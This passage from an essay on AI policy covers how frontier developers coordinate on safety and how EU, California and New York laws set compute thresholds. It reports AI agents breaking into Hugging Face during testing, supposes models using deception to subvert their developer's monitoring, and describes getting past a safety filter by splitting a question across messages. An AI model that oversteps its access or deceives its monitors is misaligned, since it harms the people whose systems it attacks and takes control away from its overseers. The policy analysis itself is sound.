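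In the 2021 model, teams could make binding promises to each other. Two teams that both promised to be careful agreed to a penalty for breaking the promise, imposed by either the other team or an institution. A team that didn't promise could be reckless without penalty, but teams willing to promise would then be reckless against it too. These promises reduced recklessness in the middle region without suppressing it where Han and colleagues considered it beneficial. However, some teams that promised and then cheated survived when punishing them slowed the punisher equally.

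These results depend on assumptions that fit frontier AI only loosely. The model had 100 players who copied whoever was doing better, whereas there are about a dozen frontier developers with their own plans. Players also noticed a broken promise by the next round. A disaster harmed only the team that caused it, so when recklessness is good for "everyone" in the model, that means only the competitors. If a disaster could kill people outside the companies, precautions would be worth taking at much lower levels of risk.

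Askell and colleagues' comparison of two industries offers some evidence from outside the models. American nuclear operators have an organisation that inspects their plants, and many observers consider it more successful than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme. One possible reason is that the nuclear regulator can monitor the operators' scheme and impose real sanctions, so plant managers risk more than their competitors' disapproval.

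### Promises with a way out

Developers' published frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments. If a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model until they are. Karnofsky argues in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment that people who disagree about how soon a danger will arrive can still agree on such a commitment. Those who expect the danger soon get safeguards, while those who doubt it will ever come expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

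Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He suggested that early commitments could include an escape clause releasing a developer if someone not following similar rules was "close to building more capable models than ours". He points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic has always warned in its policy that it might drop key commitments if others did not adopt similar ones.

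In the assurance game, an escape clause reduces a developer's loss from holding back alone, since the developer can start racing once it notices that the other is racing. If the clause raised the payoff for lone restraint from 0 to 1, each side would need to be only 50% confident that the other would hold back. A company might therefore sign a promise with an escape clause even if it would refuse the same promise without one.

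But the exit is also a punishment that any company can trigger, including one that never signed the standard. If each of twelve developers had an independent 5% chance a year of giving the others grounds to leave, the standard would have a 46% chance of collapsing within a year. The wording "close to building" also makes false alarms likely, because developers know little about their rivals' unreleased models and have a commercial reason to fear the worst.

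In its current policy, Anthropic replaces the general escape clause with commitments for particular situations:

- If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed to make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This lasts until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay until it can.
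- If it has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race in which one serious competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it doesn't promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies, and will have to use its judgement.

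The commitment to match careful competitors resembles North's strategy of restraining itself if South does. If every developer made this commitment, they would all be keeping it whether all of them were careful or none were, because in the second case nobody would have careful rivals to match. One developer would still have to be careful before the others were. The condition is also hard to meet when there are several competitors. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of five rivals was careful, and these probabilities were independent, it would be only 59% sure that all five were.

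OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Although this threshold is numerical, two honest people could easily disagree about the odds, and OpenAI would decide whether a rival's values and safety were good enough. Rivals could therefore hardly plan around receiving that help.

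### Calls to slow down together

Public declarations can make it common knowledge that developers share a concern, even when they don't create common knowledge of a rule. Askell and colleagues give the example of the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, whose many signatories endorsed avoiding an arms race. An open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier" (2026) has the same advantage over private assurances, because everyone who signs can see who else has signed.

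Amodei made his promise to bring in outside evaluators, which Altman matched, in a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". The essay also proposed that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress and that governments cooperate globally. Altman publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Three days after the essay appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

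Bringing in Amodei's evaluators is a sensible first step in an assurance game, because a developer that does so loses little if nobody follows, and its rivals can see whether it has kept its word. Coordinating the pace is harder, because neither Altman nor Amodei can tell whether the other has gone too fast unless developers agree on how to measure pace and what the limit is. Everyone also learned of Zuckerberg's remark at once, so no developer could assume that all the others expected Meta to join.

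The table compares how much a rival could observe under each promise.

| Condition | What a rival could observe |
|---|---|
| Someone outside the rules is close to a more capable model (escape clause) | Released models and public statements, but not unreleased models |
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and a clear lead | Anthropic's announcements, but little of the evidence behind them |
| All relevant competitors can show that risk is contained | Whether they have published an argument, but not whether the private evidence supports it |
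| A competitor has a better safeguard at a similar cost | Some safeguards on released products, but rarely internal security or costs |
| A careful project is close to general intelligence (OpenAI's charter) | Almost nothing until OpenAI announces its decision |
| Outside evaluators are working inside the company | Their names and published terms, but not everything they find |

The condition about evaluators is the easiest to observe, but rivals learn from it only that a check is taking place. It would reassure them more if the evaluators could tell them whether the developer had crossed an agreed line, without disclosing how the model works.

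### Trouble at the line

When everyone knows where a threshold is, developers also know how far they can go. In France, many labour regulations begin when a company has 50 employees, and Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below that size. A developer facing a threshold of 10²⁶ operations could likewise plan a run of 9.9 × 10²⁵. If the danger begins at 5 × 10²⁵, common knowledge of the threshold will make developers comfortable with unsafe runs. It may even speed them up, because each can be sure that its rivals will also go up to the threshold. Under a vaguer standard, a cautious company might stay further from the danger, although a reckless one could read the same words as permission to go further.

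A visible breach can also destroy an agreement that would have survived a hidden one. If South secretly trains a model above the limit, North and the other developers may continue to comply, but if the breach is public, they all lose confidence at once and each knows that the others have too. Diplomats therefore sometimes prefer ambiguous terms, which let a government overlook a minor violation without appearing weak.

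Hidden breaches are still dangerous, and the prospect of discovery keeps a tempted developer compliant in the repeated game. How much visibility helps depends on whether breaches are mostly deliberate or accidental. Developers could get most of the benefit of visibility by agreeing beforehand on a mild response to small or unintended breaches, as the negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did. They would reserve the threat of abandoning the standard for serious breaches.

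As training methods improve, a fixed compute threshold misses more of the models it was meant to cover, so it has to be lowered. But once developers move away from 10²⁶, they have no obvious reason to choose 4 × 10²⁵ over 3 × 10²⁵ or 6 × 10²⁵. Each may expect the others to push for a number that suits their own next model. While they argue, none of them can be sure which limit the others are observing.

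Standard-setters could avoid some of the difficulty of revising a well-known limit by publicising the method of revision as widely as the original limit. For example, they could announce at the start that the limit will fall by a factor of ten on a fixed date. That schedule might turn out too fast or too slow, but every developer would know which limit applied on any given day and that its rivals knew it too. If new evidence forced a change before then, all developers would need to adopt the new limit publicly and at the same time.

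## How do laws combine fixed thresholds with judgement?

Developers can abandon a limit they agreed to voluntarily, but a law binds all of them, including those that never wanted a limit. The main laws on frontier AI set a fixed number that determines which models or companies they cover, then leave much of what those companies must do to judgement.

| Law | Fixed test of who is covered | Duty that needs judgement | Who judges first | Who can overrule them |
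|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the provider rebuts the presumption | Assess and mitigate systemic risk | The provider | The European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Follow the developer's own safety framework | The developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same two numbers | Maintain and implement a safety framework | The developer | A court, if the attorney general sues |

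### Europe's rebuttable presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because comparing every new model with the leaders would be slow, the Act also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption is rebuttable, meaning that it stands unless the company disproves it.

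A provider, the Act's term for a company that puts a model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model adequately secure.

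A rebuttal may get easier as a model ages, because the definition compares the model with the most advanced ones. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP was close to the frontier in 2024 but is far behind it now. A provider releasing such a model today could use benchmark scores to show the gap. The model would be no safer as a result, which is also true when a compute threshold moves.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission then has to make the case for designation, so a developer just below the threshold has a much lighter burden than one just above it, which has to persuade the Commission that its model should not be designated.

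The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers the duties that follow. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires them to decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable before they go ahead with a model. To do this, they must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and allow a safety margin for uncertainty.

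A signatory must therefore commit to some thresholds before it knows the results. But it chooses the tiers and the margin, so two companies could set different thresholds for biological weapons and both follow the Code. The Commission's AI Office reviews their reasoning and can disagree with it.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a much broader duty. It would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable care" to prevent unreasonable risks of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The developer would have decided what care was reasonable, and a court could have disagreed in a case brought by the attorney general.

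In his veto message, Newsom objected to the bill's fixed threshold, saying that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that he also set up a working group.

The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advised legislators to choose a threshold that suits the law's purpose. It expressed scepticism about thresholds based only on general facts about a company, such as its size. It described training compute as the most attractive measure of cost currently available, but said that for most purposes a law should combine compute with other measures. It also recommended having a way to update thresholds over time, which could mean replacing the measure as well as changing the number.

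In *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025), the law firm O'Melveny describes SB 53 as reflecting the report's findings. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

### A duty to follow one's own policy

SB 53 covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). All frontier developers must publish basic information about a new model when they release it and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

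A frontier developer that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. A start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations but had revenue of $400 million has no such duty, however dangerous its model is.

SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it defines capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether those safeguards are adequate. The state doesn't set or approve the thresholds. SB 53 mainly lets a court decide whether a developer did what it said it would do, whereas SB 1047 would have let a court decide what a careful developer should have done.

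Some of SB 53's other numbers also depend on judgement. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Someone has to judge whether a risk is foreseeable and material.

The deadline for reporting incidents has the same problem. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, which is easy to check once everyone agrees that an incident occurred. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, there were no reports of deaths, injuries or damage close to $1 billion. The attack would most plausibly have qualified if the models had used deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring or controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The developer makes that assessment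 first, and if it decides that an event doesn't qualify, the 15-day period doesn't begin.

New York's RAISE Act takes full effect on 1 January 2027. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a March 2026 amendment gave it the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered some smaller models distilled from frontier models, if the distillation cost at least $5 million (Mondaq, *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*). The amended definition of a frontier model depends only on whether a foundation model took more than 10²⁶ operations (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*). This is simpler, but the law no longer has a direct way to cover small models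 that inherit their abilities from large ones.

New York has a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It can write rules, so it may be able to settle some questions that California leaves to developers until a case reaches court. The state's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026. Governor Hochul is also considering extensions to the law, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for out-of-control models, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

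Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and has similar requirements, but it adds independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An auditor can find out which safeguards a company used and when. But if the company's framework doesn't clearly state which safeguards it needed, the auditor has to interpret the framework before deciding whether the company complied.

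### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's framework caused this difficulty five weeks after SB 53 took effect. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of omitting misalignment safeguards that its own framework required at that level. Misalignment is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, for example by deceiving its developer or sabotaging research.

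The dispute is about the row for models with High cyber capability in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One column describes the risks, including the risk that a model able to bypass OpenAI's monitoring could undermine OpenAI's other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. The next column lists the safeguards OpenAI requires, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", but doesn't mention autonomy.

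The Midas Project read the safeguards column literally, so High cyber capability was enough to require the safeguards. OpenAI thought the condition about autonomy also applied. Because it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, it concluded that the framework didn't require the safeguards.

The plain wording of the safeguards column favours the Midas Project. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on this version, had described cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading has some support too, because it makes sense to match a safeguard to the risk described beside it. Another table also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a model combines long-range autonomy with High capability in any category. But that entry would still serve a purpose under the Midas Project's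 reading, because it would cover models that are High in biology or self-improvement.

OpenAI partly conceded the point in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on the day of the release. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and promised to clarify the intended meaning in later versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

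The answer matters because OpenAI also wrote in the system card that its internal monitoring would not be adequate for a report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. The monitoring checked the model's actions only after they had happened, so it couldn't prevent harm. If the framework required such safeguards, OpenAI would have had trouble arguing that it already had them.

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to decide whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no robust test for it, so it relied on substitute tests and its internal experts' judgement. It classified the model as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that capability out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence that the model had it. If OpenAI had taken the same precautionary approach to autonomy, the safeguards would probably have been necessary on either reading.

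The California attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. No public ruling on the complaint appears to have followed.

### What the wording can do

The complaint reveals a weakness in any law that enforces a company's own policy. A breach is easier to prove when the policy is specific, so a developer's lawyers have a reason to remove the definite commitments that make the policy useful. If OpenAI had promised only to "apply appropriate safeguards to capable models", the Midas Project would have had almost nothing to complain about.

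SB 53 only partly counters this. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public can see if it has weakened the framework. But the law doesn't prohibit it from doing so. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the requirement a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

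The penalty is also small, at most $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that has to follow a framework. Only the attorney general can sue for it. SB 53 protects statements about compliance that a developer made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, but this exception doesn't cover failing to follow the framework itself. So a court that rejected OpenAI's reading could still find a violation, even if OpenAI sincerely believed it was right.

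Legislators could require more precise frameworks. An earlier version of the RAISE Act required safety protocols specific enough that others could readily tell whether the developer had followed them, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Legislators could also borrow a rule from contract law, where courts often interpret an ambiguous term against whoever wrote it. A developer would then gain nothing from unclear drafting. It could still write a clear but undemanding framework, so the law would also need to set some minimum content.

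### General law and private judges

Developers also have duties under laws that contain no AI thresholds. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His office's complaint, *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws in its caption. It alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

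Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from conduct he calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The lawsuit matters because a court can apply such laws whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. SB 53 states that its duties add to those under other laws, so a developer could follow its framework exactly and still lose a case over how it tested its models. This gives California a backstop against weak frameworks, but only after something has gone wrong, and developers can't easily predict what a judge will require.

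Other proposals in California would have given private bodies a larger role. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers' safety practices, and developers that passed would have received some protection in lawsuits. Unless the state closely supervised every certifier, a developer might have been able to choose the one most likely to approve its practices. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with the state.

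Companies largely decide for themselves whether they comply with the White House accord of September 2026. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed this voluntary "statement of principles", which commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord also provides for outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court if a company ignores the auditors' findings.

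### Compute before capability tests

A legislature can combine fixed thresholds with judgement in several ways, and these laws already use some of them. The simplest is the compute filter that Heim and Koessler recommend, which requires developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities only if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. SB 53 works roughly like this, although the developer designs the tests.

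The weakness is that even a good test can't find dangerous models that the filter misses, because they are never tested. If ten models are dangerous and the filter catches eight, a test that recognises 90% of dangerous models will find about seven. A perfect test would find only eight. Better training methods and distillation make the filter miss more dangerous models over time. The EU's power to designate models below its threshold helps, but the Commission first has to notice them.

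### A presumption the developer can rebut

A rebuttable presumption treats a model that crosses a fixed threshold as dangerous unless the developer shows that it isn't. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best evidence, rather than on the regulator. The burden matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose officials will reject a presumption only if they are at least 80% sure that it is wrong. If they are 60% sure that a model is safe, a presumption of danger keeps the safeguards in place, while a presumption of safety lets the developer omit them.

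The developer still chooses which evidence to submit, and a regulator with too few experts may accept a weak argument because it can't find the flaw. The threshold has little effect if the regulator accepts too many rebuttals, and the presumption works as a strict rule with added paperwork if the regulator accepts none. If the regulator published its reasons for each decision, other developers and outside experts could see whether it was accepting rebuttals too easily or rejecting them all.

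### Discretion in one direction

A legislature could also fix a minimum set of safeguards and let an assessor add to them but not remove any. The earlier example of 100 models, ten of them dangerous, shows why this might work even with a biased assessor. The fixed rule missed two dangerous models, for a total loss of 120, while the assessor who gained from release missed five, for a total loss of 252.

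Now suppose safeguards apply if either the rule or the assessor flags a model. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous model is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%, so they miss one of the ten, which adds 50 to the loss. They also flag about 22 harmless models, each of which adds 1. The total loss falls to about 72, much less than with either alone. The assessor is as biased as before but can no longer override the rule.

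The benefit disappears if the rule and the assessor make the same mistakes, which could easily happen if they rely on the same test results. If the assessor also misses the two dangerous models that the rule misses, the loss stays at about 120.

One-way discretion, which lets an assessor add safeguards but not waive them, also makes a bad minimum hard to correct. The assessor must enforce a required filter even if it blocks legitimate medical research and adds little safety. Assessors may also hesitate to add a safeguard they can't later remove, so each addition should expire unless someone renews it. The minimum must come from outside the company, because under SB 53 a developer that can't relax its own framework in a particular case can still rewrite it.

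### A number with a review date

The last method is for a public body to revise the number on a schedule. California's Department of Technology must assess SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must consider how early a developer can know it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had used similar criteria to compare thresholds.

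The department can only recommend changes, which the legislature may ignore or take years to adopt. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. When thresholds can be revised faster, a developer might lobby for one that its next model would fall just below, or rush to start training before a lower one takes effect. Regulators can limit both risks by publishing the evidence they will use and a fixed date for each change, but they may then be slow to react to a new training method.

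### One ambiguous model

EU law would presume that a model trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. California and New York would not classify it as a frontier model, because it used little more than a third of the compute their laws require. Alarming results on biology tests would not change its classification in either state.

A regime could instead combine all four methods. For example, any model above 10²⁵ FLOP would have to undergo three biology tests, and a model that reached the threshold score on any of them would be presumed dangerous. The developer could rebut the presumption only by showing that there is less than a 5% chance that the model doubles a novice's likelihood of success.

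The model passes the threshold on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting, where it beats the experts, but falls short on a test of planning an entire procedure. In a small trial, novices who used it were an estimated 1.5 times as likely to succeed (95% interval 0.8 to 2.8), below the threshold of 2 for that estimate.

| Question | Who decides | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Did training exceed 10²⁵ FLOP? | An accredited auditor with the training records | Yes, so the developer must have the model tested |
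| Did the model reach the mark on any test? | An independent laboratory, using published protocols | Yes, on the written test |
| Has the developer rebutted the presumption? | The regulator, advised by biologists with no stake in the result | No |
| Are the minimum safeguards in place? | An accredited security firm | Yes |
| Does the model need anything more? | The developer or the regulator, either of which can add safeguards | Yes, monitoring of whole conversations |
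| Should the threshold or the marks change? | A public board, once a year | Not for models already in training |

The developer bases its rebuttal on the trial, which it considers more realistic than a written test. The regulator agrees that the trial is more realistic but rejects the rebuttal. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about an 18% chance that the model at least doubles a novice's likelihood of success, well above the 5% limit. The legislature used judgement to decide how much risk to accept when it chose 5%, but it did so in public and before anyone knew this model's results.

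The minimum safeguards require a filter on dangerous questions and a four-week test in which the security firm tries to steal the weights. The developer meets both requirements. The regulator's testers then find that they can get past the filter by spreading a question over several messages, so the regulator also requires monitoring of whole conversations. University biologists complain that the filter blocks their work, but neither the developer nor the regulator can waive it for them, and the board can change the minimum only at its next review.

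Six months later, the developer pays an independent laboratory to run a larger trial. The estimate falls to 1.2, with an interval from 0.9 to 1.6, and the chance of a twofold effect is now far below 5%. The regulator accepts a new rebuttal and lifts the safeguards. If the law had instead required the regulator to prove a twofold effect, the model would have gone on sale without safeguards. That would have been harmless, but nobody could have known it at the time.

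The scheme works much less well when a rival company distils an equally worrying model using 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The regulator can act only if the law also lets it extend the rules to smaller models, and if someone outside the company tests the model and reports its capabilities.
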